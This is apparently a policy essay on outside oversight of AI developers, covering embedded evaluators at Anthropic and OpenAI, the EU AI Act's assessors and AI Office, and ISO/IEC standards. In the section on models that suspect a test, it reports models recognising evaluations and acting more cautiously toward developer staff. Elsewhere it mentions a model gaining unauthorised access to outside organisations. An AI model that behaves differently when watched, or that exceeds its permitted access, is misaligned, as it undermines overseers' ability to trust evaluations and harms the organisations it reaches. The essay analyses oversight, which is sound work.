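NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports objections to these limits. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors were getting deep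 access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI's reply is a fair defence of a pilot, but the pilot is still not what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing capable partners, but also finds that the agreements fall short of the September pledge.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from independent oversight. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but under ISO/IEC's definitions it resembles a first-party check by a consultant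 more than a third-party one.

The assessors' findings are not yet known. Transluce's six weeks were not due to begin until early December. Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and one on testing and internal use.

### How independent the evaluators are

Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may be reluctant to criticise it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, chiefly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it would be checking. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

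Sharing an office could strengthen those ties. Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people, but also warns Krywko that auditors who join the Friday drinks come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evaluators may also share a developer's assumptions before they arrive. If both groups learned to think about AI risk in the same small community, they may overlook the same dangers, and a rule against owning shares would not prevent that.

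METR's record is evidence of its independence as a reviewer. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The criticism evidently did not end the relationship, since METR received closer access a few months later.

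Money is a smaller problem for METR than for the auditors in Illinois, whose clients pay them. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It can afford to lose Anthropic's free computing, but much of the value of its reports comes from access that only a developer can give. Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation.

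Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is a clear example of an evaluator depending on a company for access. The two intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce may be writing up its findings while it negotiates with OpenAI for the next project, which could put pressure on it to soften them. It may well publish a harsh report anyway, and OpenAI might accept one. A long fixed term, or a rule that only somebody outside the company could end the access, would reduce the pressure.

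Companies have reason to keep some control, because an outsider with an employee's access could leak trade secrets, or thieves could use that access to steal them. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A host can reasonably screen visitors and keep them on company equipment, but the risk of leaks or theft doesn't justify letting the host alone decide what counts as sensitive.

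Developers need some power to redact, because none could sensibly publish everything its evaluators see. Chiodo rejects that power, telling Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and I think that goes too far. Amodei committed Anthropic to not redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and OpenAI accepted a similar limit in its agreement with Apollo. But a company can follow that rule and still remove the evidence that would make an unfavourable finding convincing. An independent reviewer who saw the redacted and unredacted versions could judge whether each redaction was necessary.

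### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside large banks to supervise them. The comparison fits the daily work, because both evaluators and examiners can watch a decision being made, question the people responsible and return when circumstances change. A yearly auditor cannot easily do this.

Outside evaluators have less power than American bank examiners when they disagree with the company they are evaluating. Bank examiners can demand a bank's records and question its officers under oath, and the bank cannot make them leave. The agencies that employ them can fine a bank, remove its executives or order it to stop an unsafe practice. If METR asked for a document and Anthropic refused, METR could complain, publicize the refusal or leave.

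METR can publish its reports, which is an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential. Examiners can work in private because they have legal powers. An evaluator without those powers relies on customers, journalists and legislators to react to its reports, so redactions harm its work far more than secrecy harms a bank examiner's. Anthropic therefore weakened METR's only form of pressure when it removed most of METR's best evidence.

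Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluators' work "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Neither company has bound itself to delay a release or stop using a model internally because an evaluator objects. The arrangements also don't automatically require a new check after a major model update or an incident.

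Anthropic seems to accept that governments will have to be involved. It set a target of 15 December for proposing how they could support embedded evaluators, including the evaluators' funding, access and independence. A law could guarantee METR's access and require that its unredacted findings go to an official who can act on them, while leaving its daily work much as it is.

### Models that suspect a test

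Even an evaluator with legal powers would have trouble assessing a model that behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends, in 96% of cases. This does not prove that the model changed its behaviour, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

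Transluce found in August that frontier models can respond differently to the same task depending on who seems to be asking. The average effects were small, but when the person appeared to work at an AI developer, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models' chains of thought sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that in newer models this "is actually no longer visible".

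Chiodo would sample a model's ordinary work, when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't let evaluators anticipate new problems. A dangerous behaviour might appear only on a rare kind of task, and a random sample would probably miss it until it had caused harm. Evaluators therefore need both deliberate tests and records of ordinary use, and close access makes the records available. Apollo, for instance, will look for attempts by OpenAI's models to undermine their safeguards during internal use.

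But the users in those internal records are mostly OpenAI's own employees, and Transluce found that models are more careful with people like them. A model could behave well throughout a company's internal records and somewhat worse for a customer. Evaluators would also need records of public use to check this, which raises privacy problems that internal testing avoids.

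## The European Union's AI Act: private assessors and a public AI Office

Outside evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies agreed to it. In the European Union, however, the European Commission has had the legal power since August 2026 to demand documents and model access from any company that sells general-purpose AI there, and to fine companies that refuse.

These powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law with two tracks. One track covers AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring or policing. Before selling these systems, their makers must show that they meet the Act's requirements, and some must also convince a notified body, a private assessor that an EU member state has authorised. The other track covers general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises their developers directly.

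The Act's main duties for high-risk systems have not started. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI (the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed them by sixteen months for most high-risk uses and by a year for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| What the Act covers | Who assesses it | When the duties apply |
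|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, policing and other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as emotion recognition | The provider if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
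| General-purpose models | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

### How a vendor assesses its own hiring tool

A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The vendor of the nurse-ranking tool would do this itself, through a procedure called internal control. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, an online copy of the legal text, sets out three steps. The vendor checks that its quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products) complies with the Act. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements. It then confirms that the way it built the tool and its plan for monitoring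 the tool after sale match the documentation.

The vendor signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to test the tool first. National authorities can later ask for the documents and order corrections, but until a standard sets a limit, the vendor decides how large a gap in the tool's results between equally qualified men and women is acceptable.

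Some vendors can avoid the assessment. If a product has a listed use but poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts applications by date, the vendor may conclude that it is not high-risk. The vendor must still record its reasoning and register the product, although the Omnibus reduced the information required for registration. The nurse-ranking tool could not qualify for this exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

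### When a notified body is required

Biometrics is the only listed use for which the Act can require an outside assessor, called a notified body. The conformity assessment rules in *Article 43*, published online by the European Commission, allow makers of biometric systems to assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of complying) or substitutes written by the Commission. Otherwise, they need a notified body.

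Late standards therefore increase the demand for notified bodies. The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). If the others are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has written no substitutes, every company that launches a biometric system will need an outside assessment.

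A laboratory that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its own country. The laboratory must be independent of the companies it assesses and of their competitors, and it cannot sell them advice on the systems it reviews. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the laboratory is accredited and two months if it is not. The authority then monitors the laboratory and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. If the authority fails to act, the Commission can do so itself.

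The Omnibus also ties each designation to codes for particular uses and technologies. Separate codes cover text analysis, image analysis, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as agents. A laboratory with experience only in image recognition would need another code before it could assess an agent.

It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated for AI. States have been able to designate them since August 2025, but many were slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that only eight of the 27 had told the Commission their contact point for market surveillance by March 2026. That was a separate task, due in August 2025. To speed things up, the Omnibus lets existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices also assess the AI in those products, if an authority has already checked their independence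 and competence. They must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for such products begin.

A company can normally choose any notified body with the right designation, and the company pays the fee. This is the issuer-pays arrangement that Weil criticised in the American proposals. A public authority instead assesses biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

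The Omnibus adds an exception for high-risk systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI used one of its models to build an emotion recognition product that needed an outside assessment, the Commission would be responsible for the assessment and entrust it to a notified body. OpenAI would pay the notified body, but the Commission could dismiss it at once for inadequate work. This removes most of the notified body's incentive to be lenient, and no public money is spent on the assessment. However, the exception will rarely apply, because it excludes AI in regulated products and changes nothing for uses that vendors assess themselves.

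### What a certificate covers, and when it stops being valid

A notified body reviews both the company's quality management system and the technical documentation for the specific AI system. It can examine the training and test data, and demand further tests or run them itself. If those methods are not enough, it can ask for access to the trained model. This review involves much more than an Illinois auditor has to do.

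A certificate lasts up to four years for a biometric system and up to five for AI in a regulated product, and the company needs a reassessment to renew it. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the company doesn't correct it in time, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. A company that assesses its own system signs a declaration with no expiry date, so the systems with the least outside scrutiny also have no scheduled reassessment.

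Both kinds of system need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, defines this as a change that is made after the system goes on sale and was not planned for in the original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

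If the vendor replaces the language model inside the nurse-ranking tool, it has to test the new version to see whether the change affects compliance, and it judges the result itself. If the hospital starts using the tool to rank applicants for management posts, that probably doesn't count as a substantial modification, because the software itself hasn't changed.

Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning after sale does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider specified in the original assessment and documentation. The provider of a hiring tool could state, for example, that the tool will adjust its scoring every month in response to recruiters' decisions, and set limits on how far the scores may move. A monthly adjustment within those limits would need no new assessment, but an update that began scoring video interviews might.

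In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) recommend detailed plans for future changes to an AI system, modelled on those for medical software. Regulators would review the plans before the system is sold. The paper accepts that such plans cannot cover spontaneous changes. It also argues that ordinary fine-tuning of a general-purpose model should not count as a substantial modification unless it clearly adds risk, for instance by using very biased data or removing safeguards. This would spare companies many unnecessary assessments. But fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so a company would still need to test the result before deciding that nothing important had changed.

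The rules don't apply to a high-risk system that is already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell the same design for years without complying, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would have to comply from the start. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the vendor has until 2 August 2030 to comply. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and to postpone redesigns, including some that would make their products safer.

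### The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose AI apply to the most capable models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois. The developer must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

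If the AI Office suspects that a model helps cybercriminals, for example, it can demand the developer's test results and other documents. If these don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the developer's software interface or source code. If the evaluation raises a serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

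Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The federal proposals in the United States would require proof that a catastrophe is imminent before an emergency halt, but the Commission can act without such proof.

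The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that developers build on their own models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. These inspection powers do not cover the underlying models, for which the Office still relies on information requests and evaluations.

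### External evaluation under the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk but does not require them to involve outsiders. The commitment to outside testing comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They also agree that, after release, they will give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

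The Code allows two exceptions to outside testing before release:

- The developer can show that the new model is at least about as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been through a full assessment.
- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

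The exception for safe models saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates. But it relies heavily on the developer's own comparison, and a model may be more dangerous in ways that the earlier tests did not measure. The exception for failed searches for an evaluator is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the developer runs the search and could offer terms that few good evaluators would accept.

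Signing the Code is optional, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show the AI Office that it meets the Act's requirements. The original Act let the Commission approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, but the Omnibus removed that power. The Commission therefore lost a simple way to make the Code's outside testing binding on every developer.

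### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish post on the blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty.

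By October, the Office had also asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December it was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

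The Commission had used its power to ask questions but had not announced a fine, a restriction or a recall. In September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer can release several new models in four months, which is a short time for a regulator to build a case.

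Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model goes on the market. This exclusion may cover the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI was still testing the models internally. But the Act also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from developing their most capable models. If the exclusion applies, the AI Office may have little authority over dangerous models until they go on the market, and a recall would not help with a prototype that never left the company.

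The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If they had no other duties and worked at the pace of METR's study at Anthropic, they could complete about sixty such studies a year. That would be enough for regular checks on the few leading developers if the Office can recruit people as skilled as METR's and does not assign most of them to paperwork from smaller companies.

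Staff also need to know where to look. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. The Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a complaints tool for the public. Whistleblowers may be especially valuable because an employee can reveal a problem that the developer left out of its answers.

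### How the Act can change without new legislation

The Commission can revise parts of the Act through delegated acts, a power that officials in Illinois lack. It can use them to add or remove high-risk uses, change the computing threshold, update the assessment procedures and create new codes for notified bodies. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

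Novelli and colleagues thought in 2024 that the 10²⁵ threshold was already becoming outdated, because smaller models were growing more capable. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The developer can contest the decision, and Novelli and colleagues expect wealthy companies to do so to delay the stricter rules.

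The Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. The Commission must evaluate the law more broadly by August 2028 and August 2029, then every four years.

Monitoring after sale is supposed to supply evidence for these revisions. Once the high-risk rules apply, the vendor of the nurse-ranking tool will have to collect information on its performance in use. If the vendor discovers that the tool has unlawfully discriminated against women, it will normally have to tell the authorities within 15 days, because the Act counts a breach of fundamental-rights law as a serious incident. But the hospital sees only the ranking, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how the tool scored anyone else, so the vendor may never receive the evidence it is supposed to report.

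So far, the largest changes have come through ordinary legislation. The Omnibus banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, in response to a harm that had spread since 2024. It also delayed the high-risk rules before anyone could learn how well they worked.

### Whether more systems should need an outside assessor

The case against self-assessment is strongest where a system's mistakes hurt people who did not choose it. A hospital that buys a poor tool for ranking job applicants may still fill its posts, while good applicants are rejected and never learn why. The vendor saves money by testing less, and its customers may not notice. The same problem affects software that scores loan applicants or helps the police assess suspects, yet the Act lets vendors assess their own systems there too.

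Self-assessment also leaves the AI Office dependent on what developers tell it. The Future Society, two other advocacy groups and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties for general-purpose models rest on "self-declarations". According to Uuk's summary, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing use and test results.

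The main objection to mandatory outside review is that there may not be enough assessors. A shortage would delay useful products and hurt small companies most, because they are least able to wait. EU lawmakers have had the same worry about other products. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital goods, member states must try to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026 to avoid "bottlenecks" (*Chapter IV*, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Outside review does not guarantee safety either. A notified body had approved the quality system of the French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

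The size of the bottleneck would depend largely on how often systems needed reassessment. Suppose 2,000 systems that vendors can now assess themselves needed certificates, and notified bodies could handle 800 a year. The first round would take two and a half years. After that, renewing every certificate every four years would require only 500 assessments a year, which is within capacity. But if half of the systems had a substantial modification each year, 1,000 would need reassessment annually and the queue would keep growing. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a clear rule for approving changes in advance could do as much to prevent a bottleneck as hiring more assessors.

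The shortage is also partly a result of the rules. Laboratories have little reason to employ specialists in recruitment software while the law gives vendors no reason to pay for their work. The Commission can use a delegated act to require outside assessment for any of the listed uses, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have the capacity. That capacity may never develop without a requirement, so the Commission could announce a date several years ahead and begin with a few uses, such as hiring and credit. Article 43 also allows it to impose only part of the outside procedure, so it could start by having notified bodies review the vendor's documentation and test results, and leave the quality management system to the vendor.

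## Technical standards and management-system certificates

The EU requires the vendor of the nurse-ranking tool to check its data for bias, but lawmakers left the method to standards committees. California's agency must also consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for independent verification organisations. Private committees, whose members mostly take part at their employers' expense, therefore supply much of the detail in AI oversight.

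### How a committee writes a standard

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up a similar committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Luxembourg's national AI committee has 28 delegates, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a government data sheet.

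An international standard starts as a proposal. If enough national bodies vote for it and offer experts, a working group writes a draft and revises it in response to comments. Each national body then consults people in its own country and votes. The standard passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes oppose it.

The vote is supposed to confirm a consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest. Consensus doesn't have to be unanimous. Suppose a working group drafts a bias test for hiring tools, and the test requires 5,000 paired applications. If one vendor objects, the others can overrule it. If most vendors object, the group will probably look for a compromise, such as letting each vendor choose and justify its own number. More companies would then accept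 the standard, but two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same tool.

ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists proposed ISO projects on 24-month and 36-month tracks. European standards take six years on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Once ISO publishes a standard, the committee may wait up to five years before reviewing it.

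By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more. It had finished documents on vocabulary, data quality and the robustness of neural networks. Its guidance on the risks of generative AI was still a draft, more than three years after ChatGPT made that technology popular.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024), a guide by the certification company Schellman, describes requirements on matters such as leadership, planning and support. To meet them, a company needs a policy on AI, people responsible for carrying it out and a procedure for correcting mistakes.

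A company first chooses what its certificate covers. The vendor of a nurse-ranking tool, for example, could include that tool and leave out its payroll software. The company then goes through a list of 38 controls, such as assessing a system's effects on people and recording where data came from. In a "statement of applicability", it lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out the rest.

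The audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the company's documents and judges whether it is ready for the second stage, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether staff follow the procedures. Preparation and audit together commonly take six to twelve months. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and a full reassessment before renewal.

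Suppose the vendor's procedures require a bias test before every software update. The auditor picks three updates and asks for the test results. If one test is missing, the vendor must find out why and correct the problem. But if all three tests showed a gap between men and women that the vendor's own policy allows, the vendor could still pass, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on the gap. The vendor also does not automatically need a new audit when it replaces the language model inside the tool, so if it does this a month after a surveillance audit, the auditor may not look at the change for another eleven months.

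### The certifier, the accreditor and the certificate

The vendor chooses and pays its certifier, an issuer-pays arrangement, but an accreditation body supervises the certifier by reviewing its files and watching some of its audits. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, forbids them from advising clients on the management systems they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including rules on certifiers' competence (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025).

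According to AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*, Schellman certified AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman. The board belongs to an international forum whose members' countries recognise Schellman's certificates. AWS's certificate applies only to the services it lists. A company that builds a hiring tool on one of those services doesn't become certified, although AWS suggests that its own certificate may make certification easier for the company.

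An accreditor can catch a careless certifier, and Illinois has not provided a similar check on its auditors. But the accreditor checks how the certifier works and the certifier checks how the company works, so all three can do their jobs properly without testing a model.

ServiceNow, a business software company, publishes the scope of its certificate. The certificate covers only the management system supporting ServiceNow's AI products, including agents that use its own models and other companies' models. It covers ServiceNow "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider", under a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025. A customer can see which part of the business the auditors examined and which version of the controls they used. The scope doesn't include error rates, the identity of the models, or a list of the controls that ServiceNow left out, so a customer who wants that list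 would have to ask for the statement of applicability.

Anthropic obtained its certificate from Schellman in January 2025, before ISO/IEC had published the AI-specific rules for certifiers. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) called the certificate "independent validation" of its framework for managing risks, and said the framework includes testing to verify that systems "behave as intended". One of Anthropic's models has since gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. This doesn't show that Schellman made a mistake, because a company can have a sound procedure for finding and correcting faults and still build a model that does something harmful.

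A management-system certificate is still useful to a buyer such as the hospital, which can't easily inspect a vendor's complaint log or find out who has the authority to withdraw a faulty update. The hospital would also need test results for the tool itself, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't entitle the hospital to any.

### The late European standards

If a company follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission requested and then accepted, national authorities must presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. This "presumption of conformity" begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they must show that they meet the requirements.

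An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring this advantage. The European Commission considered using the standard for the AI Act's quality management rules but rejected it because the two differ fundamentally in their approach to risk and in the purpose of the management system. ISO standards generally define risk in terms of uncertainty, including its effects on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. For example, a vendor might consider a biased ranking a small risk to its business because rejected nurses rarely find out, but the harm to the nurses could be serious. The two approaches overlap, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess their effects on people, but a certified vendor may still have to change its procedures for Europe.

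JTC 21 wrote a separate standard on quality management, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Authorities will presume that a vendor who follows it has adequate procedures. The vendor must still show by other means that its data and rankings meet the Act's requirements, because the standards on those subjects are not ready.

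The Commission first requested the AI standards in 2023. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to a tight timetable, the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requests for standards where no established practice existed. In February 2025, about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The officials wanted requirements that left no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others could reproduce. These demands are sensible but hard to meet while researchers still disagree about how to test AI.

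CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures adopted in October 2025 to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts. If national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could skip the final vote and publish it, leaving any comments for the next version. If a group representing job applicants pointed out during the enquiry that a bias test ignores gaps in employment, companies could still spend years following the uncorrected test.

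CEN and CENELEC also postponed new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request until experts had dealt with the enquiry comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The postponement frees experts to finish overdue work but leaves them less able to respond to new risks.

The late 2026 target now looks unrealistic for at least one important standard. The draft on risk management went out for enquiry only in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry to legal effect, including a final vote that closed in June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). At the same pace, the risk management standard would gain legal effect around May 2027, leaving companies about seven months before the main high-risk rules begin. Skipping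 the final vote would save some time. The Commission could also write its own substitute, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so and preferred to consider issuing guidance.

### Faster guidance, and what to put in it

A developer that released a major model every four months would release nine during a 36-month standards project. Not every standard would go out of date that quickly. A rule requiring somebody to investigate complaints about a hiring tool makes sense whatever model the tool uses, but a test for dangerous behaviour in agents may become useless as soon as models learn to recognise it. Standards committees are therefore better suited to writing rules that apply to any model than tests that new models can quickly make obsolete.

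In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can issue guidance more quickly because it consults the public without needing everyone's agreement. It published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, about eighteen months after first asking for comments. A supplement on generative AI followed in July 2024, nine months after a presidential order requested it. NIST has also published a table matching its framework to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can use NIST's guidance within a certified management system.

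NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) started a standards initiative for AI agents in early 2026. Its aims include helping agents operate securely and work with different systems, according to *New and Emerging Specs & Standards* (2026), a bulletin from NISO, a US standards organisation. CAISI's testers can see which methods stop working and tell the people writing guidance directly. A volunteer committee might learn of the same failure much later, or not at all if the developer didn't publish it.

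Government guidance can also change for political reasons. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects, from its framework. A company that had based its bias checks on the framework could reasonably have wondered whether the framework would still include them. No single government can rewrite an international standard, though the committee responsible for it is also slower to improve it.

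The Commission's October proposal would bring some of this speed to European standards. It would set clearer deadlines and let companies use interim results from standards committees to support their claims of compliance. It would also allow wider use of specifications written elsewhere, under certain conditions. For AI, the interim results may be the most valuable part, because a vendor could start using a published draft of a bias test while the committee was still debating its scope.

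### Who can afford to attend

Agreement across many countries is worth some delay. If governments use the same definitions of accuracy and bias, vendors don't have to repeat their tests for each country. European committees adopt international standards where they exist, partly because a World Trade Organization agreement discourages countries from using standards to block imports, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains. Companies that help write a standard also have less reason to call it unworkable later.

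These benefits depend on who takes part. A large developer can pay an employee to attend meetings for several years, which few patient groups or small vendors can do. EU law therefore gives four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, a formal place in standards work. They can join any working group with the same rights as other experts and file opinions that every voter sees, according to a CEN-CENELEC presentation (2026). However, they are only observers on the main technical committees. The EU pays the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is a small part.

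The makeup of JTC 21 is in dispute. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an unsigned online article, reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. The independents could include consultants with corporate clients, which might explain some of the difference. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

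The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that the work requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This argument is good when the committee is deciding what a system should record in its logs, but much weaker when it is deciding how large a gap between men and women a hiring tool may show, because rejected applicants are the ones harmed by a lenient limit.

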